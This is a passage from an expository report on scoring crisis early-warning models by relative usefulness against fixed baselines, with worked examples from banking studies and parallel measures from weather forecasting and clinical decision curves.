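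If a preference is converted correctly from μ to θ, the two baselines select the same policy, because θ = 0.5 corresponds to μ = P2. They can select different policies if θ stays fixed while the base rate changes. Without an indicator, a central banker with θ = 0.4 would never warn, whether events make up 1% of quarters or 60%. This is because, as explained earlier, a fixed θ makes a miss equivalent to fewer false alarms as events become more common.

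Leaving out the base rate has a practical advantage, because an official can calculate min[θ, 1 − θ] before any data arrive and nobody can dispute it afterwards. Sarlin's baseline needs a value for P1, and the right one isn't always obvious.

### One preference, two best guesses

Holopainen and Sarlin tested their methods twice with μ = 0.8, first by cross-validation and then using only past data, and the best guess in the second test was the opposite of the best guess in the first. The second test began in the second quarter of 2005, so it covered the run-up to the global financial crisis.

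| | Cross-validated test | Real-time test |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 93 | 91 |
| Non-events | 1,059 | 251 |
| Base rate | 8.1% | 26.6% |
| Never warning | 74.4 | 72.8 |
| Always warning | 211.8 | 50.2 |
| Loss of signal extraction | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Relative usefulness of signal extraction | 6% | −39% |

Signal extraction, the simplest of the twelve methods, bases its warnings on a single indicator. Here that was the debt service ratio, which compares the debt payments of households and firms with their income. In the real-time test, the method missed 66 events and gave 85 false alarms.

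Compared with never warning, the method did about equally well in both tests, removing 6% of the loss in the first and 4% in the second. Its relative usefulness fell to −39% because the baseline changed. In the second test, more than a fifth of quarters were events, so always warning had a lower loss (50.2) than never warning and became the baseline.

The −39% is a better measure of the method than the 4% it scored against never warning. In the real-time test, the method flagged 27% of the events and 34% of the non-events, so its warnings were more common in safe quarters than in dangerous ones. Issuing the same number of warnings at random would have produced an average loss of about 65.5 and a score of 10% against never warning. When events are this common, almost any policy that warns fairly often will beat never warning. The smaller of the two losses is a better standard because a method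 that flags safe quarters more often than dangerous ones can never score above zero against it.

### Whose base rate counts?

The real-time baseline of 50.2 depends on hindsight, because an official in 2005 could not have known that 27% of the coming quarters would be events. The full dataset contains only 93 events, so if both tests draw on the same quarters, nearly all of them came after the real-time test began. An official who looked at the earlier record would have decided never to warn.

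Rönnqvist and Sarlin call the baseline the best guess "according to prior probabilities", as they had in an earlier paper, *Detect & Describe* (2015). "Prior" here means the probability before looking at any indicators, and their formula takes it from the cases under evaluation rather than from earlier data. In the earlier paper, 10.7% of the cases were events. The choice between them hardly matters when researchers split their data at random, since the fitting and test data then have almost the same base rate, but it matters a great deal when the test data come from a later period.

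Sarlin and von Schweinitz re-estimated a logit model of financial crises in 28 countries every quarter from 2005 to 2009. With μ = 0.8 and the usual way of choosing the threshold, the model had 104 hits, 60 misses, 132 false alarms and 55 cases where it correctly gave no alarm. Its loss was 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 132 = 74.4.

| Base rate the official relies on | Best guess | Loss of that guess in the test | Model's score |
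|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | Always warn | 37.4 | −0.99 |
| Earlier data (19%) | Never warn | 131.2 | +0.43 |

Sarlin and von Schweinitz report only the first score. The second is recalculated from their counts and assumes an official who relies on the data up to early 2005. Events made up 19% of that data, just under the 20% at which always signaling becomes a better choice than never signaling, so the official never signals during the test and misses all 164 events.

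(Sarlin and von Schweinitz give an out-of-sample base rate of 36% in their text, but the counts in their table imply 164 of 351, or 47%. Always warning is the best guess at either figure. With the same error rates, a base rate of 36% would give a score of about −0.53 instead of −0.99.)

The positive score is fragile because the official's choice was close. On the earlier data, never warning gave a loss of 0.152 per observation and always warning gave 0.162. If the earlier base rate had been 21%, the official would have warned every time, and the model would have scored −0.99 by either method.

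The recalculation also doesn't show that the model put its warnings in the right places, since it flagged 63% of the events and 71% of the non-events. Random warnings at the same overall frequency would have had a loss of about 68 and scored +0.48 compared with never warning. Sarlin and von Schweinitz attribute the negative scores in their table to crises being much more frequent out of sample. For this row, that explains the size of the negative score better than its sign, because the score would still have been −0.12 with the same error rates and a base rate of 19%.

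The argument for using the test period's base rate is that a model then cannot raise its score merely by warning often in a bad period or seldom in a good one. Anyone can also calculate the score from the four published counts, without deciding how many years of history the imaginary official would have consulted. The baseline uses hindsight for only one decision, whether to warn throughout the period, although in a test dominated by one global crisis that decision made a difference of 93.8 units.

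The case for the earlier base rate is that it gives a baseline officials could have followed at the time. To judge whether the authorities would have been better off with the model, it should be compared with the policy they would have followed without it, including any mistakes. A model that warned often before 2008 might have been valuable to an institution that would otherwise have done nothing, even if it was poor at distinguishing the countries in danger from the rest.

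An official without a model could also update the base rate during the test, which seems fairer than holding it at its 2005 value, but the information needed arrives late. Sarlin and von Schweinitz's model looks six quarters ahead, so whether a quarter was calm or pre-crisis is certain only once a crisis has followed or six quarters have passed without one. In the second quarter of 2007, an official could be sure a quarter had been calm only if it dated from 2005 or earlier.

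The test period's base rate is the better choice for judging whether a model's signals carry information, and it should be the default because it is harder to manipulate. A claim that a model would have helped policymakers also needs the second comparison and the base rate used in it. The choice affects the verdict on the models but not their ranking, since every model tested on the same observations is compared with the same baseline.

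### Harder baselines

Few authorities would warn every quarter or never warn. Holopainen and Sarlin acknowledge that policy is mostly discretionary, so the practical alternative to a new model is usually a committee with its own data, experience and older models.

Uhlig (2014), an economist at the University of Chicago, raised this point in a discussion of research on financial stress. He asked whether comparing a new method with a small statistical model of three or five variables was "too easy", and whether the analyses helped anyone see a crisis coming in real time better than staring at the crisis indicator did. He said researchers should show convincingly that their method would have seen the global crisis coming by 2006 or the euro area crisis by 2009, and should "tone it down a notch or two" if they couldn't.

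The same calculation works for any rival. The rival's loss on the same observations replaces the baseline loss, and the score is the share of that loss the new model removes. The rival is often an established model. *Predicting bank distress in Europe* compares three machine-learning methods with a traditional logit model and finds that one of the three, the random forest, performs best on new data. In *Network linkages to predict bank distress*, Constantin, Peltonen and Sarlin start with models that use only each bank's own characteristics. They then add estimated links between banks, based on how their share prices move together under heavy stress, and find that the models with links consistently do better.

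Holopainen and Sarlin's real-time results show what difference a tougher rival makes. The losses and the scores against logit below follow from their counts.

| Method | Loss | Score against always warning | Score against logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 11.2 | 78% | 57% |
| Random forest | 18.8 | 63% | 28% |
| Logit | 26.2 | 48% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes | 34.8 | 31% | −33% |
| Signal extraction | 69.8 | −39% | −166% |

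Naive Bayes, a method that treats the indicators as unrelated to one another, removes almost a third of the baseline loss. The logit model removes more, so a central bank that already had it would do worse by switching to naive Bayes. Nearest neighbours, which classifies each quarter by the most similar quarters in the past, has a lower loss than both the baseline and the logit model.

A more sophisticated baseline isn't necessarily harder to beat. If signal extraction were the baseline in this test, the logit model's score would rise from 48% to 62%, because that simple indicator did worse than warning every quarter. Researchers who want to use a simple indicator should compare it with the two fixed policies and use whichever of the three has the lowest loss as the baseline.

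Persistence, the policy of assuming that the latest known state will continue, is a natural baseline in many forecasting problems but works badly here because each quarter's status is known only after a delay. If an official knew whether the previous quarter had been an event, and warned whenever it had, they would miss only the first quarter of each run-up in the cross-validated test. With at most 15 crises, and assuming no gaps in the data, they would have a loss of no more than 12 and a score of at least 84%, higher than eight of the twelve methods achieved. Nobody can do this in practice, because Holopainen and Sarlin's warning window closes more than a year before the crisis, and nobody knows that a quarter belonged to the window until the crisis arrives. Uhlig's suggestion of watching a stress indicator is a workable version of persistence, since it relies on conditions that people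 can observe at the time.

Expert judgement is the most relevant benchmark and the hardest to score. Committees seldom record a yes-or-no warning for every country in every quarter, and later recollections of who predicted the crisis are a poor substitute. Their judgement may also already draw on early-warning models, in which case the comparison measures what one more model adds. For a fair test, an authority would have to record its own warnings before seeing the new model's, and do so for years.

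The fixed policies are still useful because they need no such records and readers can calculate their losses from a published table. But beating them shows only that a model does better than a guess based on the base rate. An authority deciding whether to replace its current methods also needs to know how those methods performed over the same quarters.

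## Relative usefulness: the share of avoidable loss a model removes

On the European data, the logit model's loss was 34.2 units, and an official without a model would have had a loss of 74.4. The model therefore saves an official with μ = 0.8 a total of 40.2 units. Two scores express this saving:

absolute usefulness: Ua = baseline loss − L(μ)

relative usefulness: Ur = Ua / baseline loss = 1 − L(μ) / baseline loss

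For the logit model, Ur is 40.2 / 74.4, or 54%. Ua is an average per observation, like the loss itself, so it is 40.2 / 1,152, or 0.035.

Alessi and Detken's measure used only the subtraction. Sarlin added the division to show what proportion of the available usefulness a model captures. A perfect model would have no loss and so save all 74.4 units, and the logit model saved a little over half of that. In practice, even the best possible forecaster would make some errors and score below 100%, because crises depend partly on things that no indicator records.

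### Equal accuracy, unequal usefulness

Nearest neighbours, the best of Holopainen and Sarlin's twelve methods, had 4 misses and 11 false alarms in the cross-validated test. Its loss was 4 × 0.8 + 11 × 0.2 = 5.4, so it removed 69.0 of the 74.4 units, or 93%. Signal extraction had 78 misses and 39 false alarms. Its loss was 62.4 + 7.8 = 70.2, so it removed only 6%.

Signal extraction and the logit model each made 117 mistakes, so their accuracy is identical, but signal extraction had 60 more misses and 60 fewer false alarms. At μ = 0.8, a miss adds 0.6 units more loss than a false alarm, so signal extraction's total loss is 36 units higher.

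| Method | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 4 | 11 | 98.7% | 93% |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 22 | 97.9% | 92% |
| Extreme learning machine | 6 | 18 | 97.9% | 89% |
| Neural network | 8 | 11 | 98.4% | 88% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 14 | 18 | 97.2% | 80% |
| Random forest | 21 | 12 | 97.1% | 74% |
| Classification tree | 21 | 15 | 96.9% | 73% |
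| Naive Bayes | 21 | 66 | 92.4% | 60% |
| Logit LASSO | 17 | 101 | 89.8% | 55% |
| Logit | 18 | 99 | 89.8% | 54% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 17 | 122 | 87.9% | 49% |
| Signal extraction | 78 | 39 | 89.8% | 6% |

Linear discriminant analysis, an older method related to logit, has the lowest accuracy of the twelve, yet it removes almost half of the baseline loss. It gave many false alarms, but it missed 61 fewer event quarters than signal extraction. One percentage point of Ur in these data equals 0.74 units of loss, slightly less than the loss from one miss or four false alarms. The gap in the table between logit and logit LASSO, a version that drops weak indicators, is equivalent to half a miss.

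The ranking dates from 2015 and is more useful as an illustration of the measure than as a guide to the best current methods. The random split of the data also favours the flexible methods. Nearest neighbours used only the two most similar quarters in the fitting data, which were probably often those just before and after the quarter being classified, in the same country. Later comparisons have had mixed results on whether more complex models perform better. The random forest outperformed logit in *Predicting bank distress in Europe*, while Bei, a researcher at the Bank of Beijing, concluded that simpler crisis models can match or outperform more complex machine-learning ones.

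Holopainen and Sarlin added up the errors from all ten parts of the data before calculating Ur. Averaging ten separate scores would have given a different answer. Suppose one part has 12 events and another has 6, and a model has 2 misses and 10 false alarms in each. Its loss is 3.6 in both, but the baselines are 9.6 and 4.8, so the scores are 62.5% and 25%, which average 44%. The pooled loss is 7.2 against a pooled baseline of 14.4, which gives 50%. Pooling is better here because the official cares about the total loss, and a part with few events should not count as much as a part with many.

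### Percent and percentage points

A usefulness figure that hasn't been divided by the baseline loss is easy to misread. Alessi and Detken report a usefulness of 0.17 to 0.18 at θ = 0.4 for their best indicators, which were consumption growth and the gaps for long-term interest rates and share prices, with a separate threshold for each country. Ignoring the indicators gives a loss of 0.40, and using them reduced it to about 0.22 or 0.23. This is a reduction of 17 to 18 percentage points, or about 43–45% of the baseline loss, though Alessi and Detken interpret it as a 17–18% reduction.

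They correctly describe another result as a reduction of "25 percentage points". At θ = 0.5, the global credit gap reduced the loss from 0.50 to 0.25, removing half of the baseline loss.

The mistake makes the indicators look worse than they are, by an amount that depends on θ. The next table gives the best indicator at each θ when all 18 countries share one threshold rule. The shares in the last column are approximate because Alessi and Detken round usefulness to two decimals.

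| θ | Best indicator | Usefulness | Baseline loss | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global M1 gap | 0.03 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.3 | Global M1 gap | 0.07 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.4 | Global credit gap | 0.14 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 0.5 | Global credit gap | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | Global credit gap | 0.17 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.8 | GDP gap | 0.07 | 0.2 | 35% |

Alessi and Detken called the gains at θ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 marginal. That is fair at 0.2 on either measure, but the best indicator at 0.8 removes about the same share of the baseline loss as the best one at 0.4. The indicator at 0.8 gave a warning in 99% of the quarters that needed one and in 63% of the others. A central banker with θ = 0.8 would otherwise warn all the time, so the indicator's benefit comes from giving no warning in 37% of the calm quarters.

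### How good the hit rate has to be

Dividing by the baseline also makes it possible to write Ur in terms of the two error rates and a single number. Let k be the loss from always warning divided by the loss from never warning:

k = (1 − μ)·P2 / (μ·P1)

In the European data at μ = 0.8, k is 211.8 / 74.4, or 2.85. When k is at least 1, never warning is the best guess and the baseline loss is μ·P1. Dividing each part of the model's loss by μ·P1 gives

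Ur = 1 − T1 − k·T2 = hit rate − k × false-alarm rate

The logit model has a hit rate of 80.6% and a false-alarm rate of 9.3%, and 80.6% − 2.85 × 9.3% is 54%, as before.

A model therefore helps only if its hit rate is more than k times its false-alarm rate. For this official, a model that flags 20% of calm quarters must flag 57% of the dangerous ones to match a policy of never warning. The same condition requires the noise-to-signal ratio to be below 1/k, which is 0.35 here. Alessi and Detken were right that a ratio below 1 is too easy a test.

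When k is less than 1, always warning is the best guess, and the formula becomes its mirror image:

Ur = 1 − T2 − T1/k = correct-silence rate − miss rate / k

The correct-silence rate is the share of non-events for which the model gives no warning. In the real-time test, for example, where events were much more common, k was 50.2 / 72.8, or 0.69. The logit model had a correct-silence rate of 63.7% and missed 11.0% of the events, so its score was 63.7% − 11.0% / 0.69, or 48%.

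At k = 1 the two fixed policies have the same loss, and both formulas reduce to the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. Choosing a threshold by this index is the same as choosing it by relative usefulness with μ = P2, so it requires a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, although people sometimes use it as if it didn't. In the European data, it treats one miss as equivalent to 11.4 false alarms.

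The formulas also work for Alessi and Detken's loss, with k = (1 − θ)/θ. At θ = 0.2, k is 4, and the M1 gap's hit rate of 38% and false-alarm rate of 6% give a score of 14%, which matches the 15% in the table apart from rounding.

### Reading the score off an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's hit rate (vertical axis) against its false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every warning threshold. When the threshold is so high that the model never warns, both rates are zero and the curve is at the bottom left corner. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, until the model always warns and the curve reaches the top right corner. Random warnings lie, on average, on the diagonal between these corners. A good model's curve rises steeply from the bottom left and passes close to the top left corner, where a perfect model would be.

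When k is at least 1, Ur is the height at which a line with slope k through the model's point meets the left edge of the diagram, because the line falls by k times the false-alarm rate between the point and the edge. The logit model's point is at a height of 80.6%, and its line meets the edge at 54%. All points on such a line have the same loss, so the official has no reason to prefer one to another. If the line meets the vertical axis below the bottom left corner, Ur is negative.

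If k is less than 1, we extend the line up to the top edge instead. Ur is then the distance from the point where they meet to the top right corner, as a share of the edge's length.

The best threshold for an official is the point on the curve whose line gives the highest score. Two officials can choose different points on the same curve because their lines have different slopes, so the curve alone is not enough for a decision. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025), a study of stock market crashes, plots ROC curves for several models and crisis periods. Its random forest caught a large share of the crash periods but also gave many false alarms, which the study suggests may be acceptable for early warning. Whether they are acceptable depends on k, because the same point on a curve can be excellent for an official whose k is 1 and worse than useless for one whose k is 10.

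The diagram also shows why a model with a negative score can still contain information. Suppose a model flags 40% of events and 20% of non-events. Its warnings are twice as likely before a crisis as at other times, so its point is well above the diagonal. But with k = 2.85 its score is −17%, because its false alarms add more loss than its hits remove. A higher threshold might give a positive score. Warning at random in 15% of the European quarters, about as often as the logit model did, would give an even lower average score of −28%.

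Negative scores have a wider range than positive ones. The worst possible model misses every event and flags every non-event, and its score is −k when k is at least 1. In the European data that is −285%, so a score of −50% is less than a fifth of the way to the worst possible score, while +50% is halfway to the best.

### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Sarlin and von Schweinitz point out that the loss, Ua and Ur always give the same ranking for a single dataset and a single μ. Ur values are not comparable when the preference or the base rate differs.

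Every row of the next table scores the same 75 hits and 99 false alarms from the logit model. Only the official's preference changes.

| μ | k | Best guess without a model | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11.4 | Never warn | −26% |
| 0.60 | 7.6 | Never warn | 10% |
| 0.80 | 2.85 | Never warn | 54% |
| 0.919 | 1 | Either | 71% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Always warn | 58% |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | Always warn | −78% |

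In practice, an official with μ = 0.5 or 0.99 would move the threshold and do better than this. But even with the best threshold for each preference, scores tend to be highest near k = 1, where the best guess without the model has the highest loss.

Rönnqvist and Sarlin (2014), in *Bank Networks from Text*, give a case where a careless comparison would mislead. They studied 27 large European banks and tried to predict distress up to 24 months ahead. Models that used only measures of a bank's size or prominence reached at most 41% at μ = 0.9. A richer model, which combined the bank's prominence in the news with indicators such as its capital, earnings and funding, scored 47% at μ = 0.8. Someone who set these two figures side by side might think that the extra indicators added little. At μ = 0.9, however, the richer model scored 61%, so the real gap was 20 percentage points or more. (Adding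 data on each country's economy and banking sector raised the scores above 90%, but with about two dozen indicators and only 27 banks, some of that is probably overfitting.)

A change in the base rate can hide a decline in a model's performance. Holopainen and Sarlin's logit model scored 54% in the cross-validated test and 48% in the real-time test, even though its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 36% and its hit rate rose only from 81% to 89%. The score fell only slightly because events made up 27% of the real-time sample, and false alarms lower the score less when there are fewer calm quarters. With the real-time error rates and the original base rate of 8%, the logit model would have scored −14%. Nearest neighbours' score fell further, from 93% to 78%, but the same adjustment gives it 81%, so its performance held up much better than the logit model's in the real-time test.

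The base rate is also partly the researcher's choice. In *Predicting bank distress in Europe*, Malikkidou and Strohbach had to decide how weak a bank must be to count as distressed, because very few large banks fail outright. One of their criteria is a main capital ratio less than half a percentage point above what supervisors require and expect. They chose that margin because about 5% of their observations, from 176 banks between 2017 and 2023, fall below it. With a base rate of 5% and μ = 0.8, k is 4.75. If they had set the margin so that 10% of observations counted as events, k would have been 2.25. A model with the logit model's error rates would score 36% under the first definition and 60% under the second.

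A reader can compare two studies by taking the hit rate and false-alarm rate from each and applying the same k to both. This is slightly unfair to both models, because each study tuned its threshold to its own k, but it is much better than comparing the published scores. With the full ROC curves, the reader could remove most of the unfairness by choosing each model's best threshold for the new k.

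Models with the same Ur can also catch different shares of the events, so an Ur of 50% doesn't mean that half were caught. In the European data at μ = 0.8, a model could score 50% by catching half of the events with no false alarms, or by catching all 93 with 186 false alarms. When k is at least 1, Ur can't exceed the hit rate, and it equals the hit rate only if there are no false alarms. The logit model, for example, has an Ur of 54% and a hit rate of 81%. When k is less than 1, the upper limit on Ur is instead the correct-silence rate.

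### When absolute usefulness is the better number

Ur leaves out how much loss there was to remove. A model that removes 10% of an enormous loss may be worth running when one that removes 90% of a trivial loss is not. Holopainen and Sarlin therefore note that Ua is better suited to comparisons across different values of μ.

Their advice needs a qualification because the unit of loss changes with μ. The weights on a miss and a false alarm always add up to 1, so a false alarm is worth 0.2 units at μ = 0.8 but only 0.1 at μ = 0.9. If an unnecessary investigation costs both officials the same amount of money, the savings should be measured in false alarms. In the bank data from Peltonen and colleagues, the model saved about 112 units at μ = 0.8 and 186 at μ = 0.9, which equal about 560 and 1,860 false alarms. On that assumption, the model was worth 3.3 times as much to the second official, rather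 than the 1.7 times suggested by the original units.

Dividing Ua by 1 − μ converts it to an equivalent number of false alarms. For the logit model this gives 0.035 / 0.2, or about 0.17 false alarms per country-quarter. An authority that monitors 15 countries would save the equivalent of about ten false alarms a year compared with never warning. If it knows what an unnecessary investigation costs, it can compare that saving with the cost of the data and staff the model needs, which the 54% figure does not allow.

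Ua still depends on the base rate, and it doesn't show how close a model comes to perfection. In the European data, a Ua of 0.035 is 54% of what a perfect model would achieve, but for an official with μ = 0.2, even a perfect model would have a Ua of only 0.016.

### Applying the measure to recent results

Recent studies often report counts, detection rates or F-scores, but readers who know their own costs can often use these to work out whether the warnings would be useful to them.

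*ASRI* tests its index of risk in cryptocurrency markets on only four crises. Lowering the warning threshold from 70 to 50 catches three of them instead of two, but adds 102 false-alarm days to the original 7. The index missed the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens at both thresholds, having peaked at 46 before the warning window. The paper recommends 50 for risk managers who would find a missed crisis catastrophic and 70 for those who want fewer false alarms. The lower threshold is better only for someone who considers a missed crisis worse than 102 extra days of false alarms.

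| Cost of a missed crisis, in false-alarm days | Share of never-warning loss removed, threshold 70 | Share removed, threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44% | −16% |
| 200 | 49% | 61% |

These scores use never warning as the baseline. With only four crises, one more or one fewer would move them a long way.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* reports a model that looks ten trading days ahead. At its three alarm budgets, the model caught 11.5%, 24.1% and 42.5% of episodes, typically five to seven trading days in advance. The paper leaves users to choose a budget based on their costs. But the loosest budget caught 3.7 times as many episodes as the tightest, with only 2.7 times as many false alerts. A user who counts only misses and false alerts therefore has no reason to choose the tightest of the three, because if its warnings are worth having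 at all, those at the loosest are worth more.

*An Interaction-Aware Decision Framework for FDIC-Assisted Distressed Bank Acquisitions* shows what can happen without a baseline.

The 2026 paper tests models that predict whether a bank's shares will gain relative to a benchmark when the bank buys a failed bank from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Predicting a gain for every purchase gives an F-score of 0.778, higher than any of the models achieves at the usual threshold of 0.5, so the paper gives the F-score little weight and relies on other measures.

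An F-score of 0.778 for that constant rule implies that about 64% of the purchases produced a gain. The paper treats a wrong "yes" as more costly than a wrong "no". If a wrong "yes" is more than 1.75 times as costly, the best guess without a model is never to buy, and always saying "yes" has negative relative usefulness. At three times the cost, its relative usefulness is −71%. If the ratio is below 1.75, always saying "yes" is the best guess without a model, so its relative usefulness is zero.

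## The same measure in weather forecasting, medicine and speaker recognition

Meteorologists encountered the problem with accuracy long before economists did. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States were correct. Tornadoes are so rare that never forecasting one would have scored even higher. Murphy (1996) reports in *The Finley Affair* that within six months three papers had pointed out faults in Finley's method or proposed other measures.

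One of the critics was the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) describes his "utility of the method" as the share of hits times the profit from each hit, minus the share of false alarms times the loss from each false alarm. This is the gain over never warning. Weather forecasters, medical statisticians and speaker-recognition engineers have since developed scores that also allow for the other fixed policy, always warning, and these scores are the same as relative usefulness but have different names.

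### Weather: what protection costs

The weather version starts from the cost–loss model. The model dates from the early twentieth century, and J. C. Thompson and Allan Murphy later did much to develop it. On each occasion, someone exposed to bad weather can either pay a cost C for protection or suffer damage L if the bad weather comes. (This L is different from the weighted loss L(μ).) ECMWF's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* (1998) gives the example of a road authority, for which C is the cost of gritting the roads and L is the cost of accidents and delays on icy ones.

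Suppose gritting costs £1,000 a night and an untreated icy night does £8,000 of damage. Of 100 winter nights, 20 are icy. A forecast warns of 17 of them, misses 3 and gives 12 false alarms.

| Policy | Nights gritted | Icy nights left untreated | Total expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grit | 0 | 20 | £160,000 |
| Always grit | 100 | 0 | £100,000 |
| Follow the forecast | 29 | 3 | £53,000 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 20 | 0 | £20,000 |

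At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, measured the value of forecasts relative to a perfect one. The formula for this relative economic value is

V = (expense of the cheaper fixed policy − expense with the forecast) / (expense of the cheaper fixed policy − expense with a perfect forecast)

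Here V is (100,000 − 53,000) / (100,000 − 20,000), or 59%.

The formula doesn't look like relative usefulness, because it charges for correct warnings and has an extra term in the denominator. Both differences disappear if we subtract what a perfect forecaster would pay. Per occasion, that is P1·C, the cost of protecting before every event. V contains only differences between expenses, so taking the same amount off all of them doesn't change it. What remains is

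- always protecting: C − P1·C = P2·C
- never protecting: P1·L − P1·C = P1·(L − C)
- following the forecast: (L − C)·P1·T1 + C·P2·T2
- a perfect forecast: 0

A false alarm therefore costs C and a miss costs L − C, as in the economists' loss that charged for every warning. With the perfect forecaster's expense at zero, the value is

V = 1 − [(L − C)·P1·T1 + C·P2·T2] / min[P1·(L − C), P2·C]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by L turns the two costs into the weights 1 − C/L and C/L, which add up to 1. If μ = 1 − C/L, the numerator is L(μ), the denominator is the baseline loss, and V equals Ur.

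The road authority's μ is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, so a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, although the damage is eight times the cost of gritting. The forecast's 3 misses and 12 false alarms give a loss of 2.625 + 1.5 = 4.125 units. Always gritting gives 80 false alarms and a loss of 80 × 0.125 = 10 units. The forecast's loss is 59% lower, as before.

The model assumes that protection always works. If gritting prevented only half of the damage, the authority would have to replace L with the preventable £4,000. A miss would then cost £3,000 more than a correct warning, and μ would fall to 0.75. Early action can likewise prevent only part of the harm from a financial crisis, so someone who sets μ from the full cost of a crisis will warn too often.

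Weather forecasters add total spending to the economists' version of the measure. The forecast cut the authority's spending by 47%, from £100,000 to £53,000. It scores 59% because even a perfect forecast would have saved only £80,000, leaving spending of £20,000. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* recommends calculating the saving by multiplying the score by what a perfect forecast would save, which here is 59% of £80,000, or about £47,000.

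Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* evaluates a yes-or-no forecast, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in a day. The data cover the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost–loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with a ratio above 0.6 or below 0.2 got none. In this report's terms, the forecast was most useful at a μ of about 0.7 and had no value below 0.4 or above 0.8.

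The few published estimates of real cost–loss ratios are mostly outside that useful range. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads. These correspond to a μ between 0.875 and 0.99. These users may not care about a millimetre of rain, but anyone with such ratios would have done better to take precautions every day than to follow that forecast. Forecasts of rarer events are more useful to them, because the value peaks where C/L equals the base rate. ECMWF's probability forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, were valuable mainly to users with low ratios, and their value reached about 60%.

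ECMWF still uses the score, now usually called potential economic value. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* applies it to forecasts, made seven days ahead, of unusually high temperatures about 1.5 km above the ground in the winter of 2021–22. A set of 50 forecasts run together was worth more than a single forecast, and to a wider range of users.

### Medicine: net benefit and decision curves

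In medicine the event is a disease, a warning is a decision to treat or test further, and the fixed policies are "treat all" and "treat none". Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, is now common in clinical research. The method requires the doctor to choose a threshold probability t, the lowest probability of disease at which treatment would be worthwhile. A doctor with t = 0.2 would treat a patient who has a one-in-five chance of disease, and so accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

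*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines net benefit in terms of sensitivity (the hit rate), specificity (the correct-silence rate) and prevalence (the base rate). In the notation used here it is

net benefit = P1·(1 − T1) − P2·T2·t/(1 − t)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* calls the fraction t/(1 − t) an exchange rate. It expresses false alarms in units of hits, so at t = 0.2 each false alarm subtracts a quarter of a hit. Net benefit is 0 when nobody is treated and P1 for a perfect model.

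The doctor's t is 1 − μ. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives

L(μ) = μ·(P1 − net benefit)

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves the same relation but calls the loss "regret". At t = 0.2, the logit model from the European banking data has a net benefit of (75 − 99/4) / 1,152, or 0.044, and a perfect model would have 0.081. The ratio of the two, 54%, is the logit model's relative usefulness.

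The division is this simple only when treating nobody is the better fixed policy. In general,

Ur = (net benefit of model − net benefit of best fixed policy) / (P1 − net benefit of best fixed policy)

Baker and colleagues introduced this ratio to medicine in 2009 as relative utility. Dudbridge (2020), in *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes*, derives one formula for t above the base rate and another for t below it. These are the two formulas for Ur given earlier, with k = [t/(1 − t)]·(P2/P1). Dudbridge also extends the measure to tests for several diseases at once, such as CancerSEEK, a blood test for eight cancers, and lets each disease have its own weight.

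Most clinical papers report net benefit without dividing it, so the result is easy to misjudge. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief* studies patients poisoned by organophosphates, a class of pesticides, and gives net benefits at t = 0.2 for the patients used to build the model and for a separate validation group. The base rates and the last column below are calculated from those figures.

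| Patients | Base rate | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, treat all | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 used to build the model | 53% | 0.461 | 0.414 | 40% |
| 42 in the validation group | 31% | 0.214 | 0.137 | 45% |

The model's net benefit fell by more than half in the validation group, but the outcome was also much less common there, so even a perfect model would have scored only 0.310, down from 0.531. The model removed about the same share of the avoidable loss in both groups. With 42 patients that share is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.214 runs from 0.077 to 0.357.

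*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticizes net benefit as unintuitive because a perfect model does not always score 1. Rousson and Zumbrunn had already proposed an "overall net benefit" that also counts patients whom the model correctly leaves untreated. This fixes the top of the scale at 1 for a perfect model but does not fix the bottom, whereas relative utility fixes both. On the European data at t = 0.2, the logit model would have an overall net benefit of 0.81, which is less impressive than it looks because never warning would score 0.60.

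### A curve instead of a single score

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability t, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Medicine's main addition is to show results across the whole range of preferences, since doctors and patients disagree about how bad an unnecessary treatment is.

Rousson and Zumbrunn give an example from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. Of 4,658 people, 1,403 (30%) died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model based only on cholesterol beat both treating everyone and treating nobody for t between about 0.15 and 0.35. A second model, which added sex, age, body mass index and two blood pressure readings, beat both policies for t between about 0.15 and 0.5. For a doctor with t = 0.45, the cholesterol model is no better than treating nobody, but the larger model still helps. A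 doctor with t = 0.1 should treat everyone, whichever model is available.

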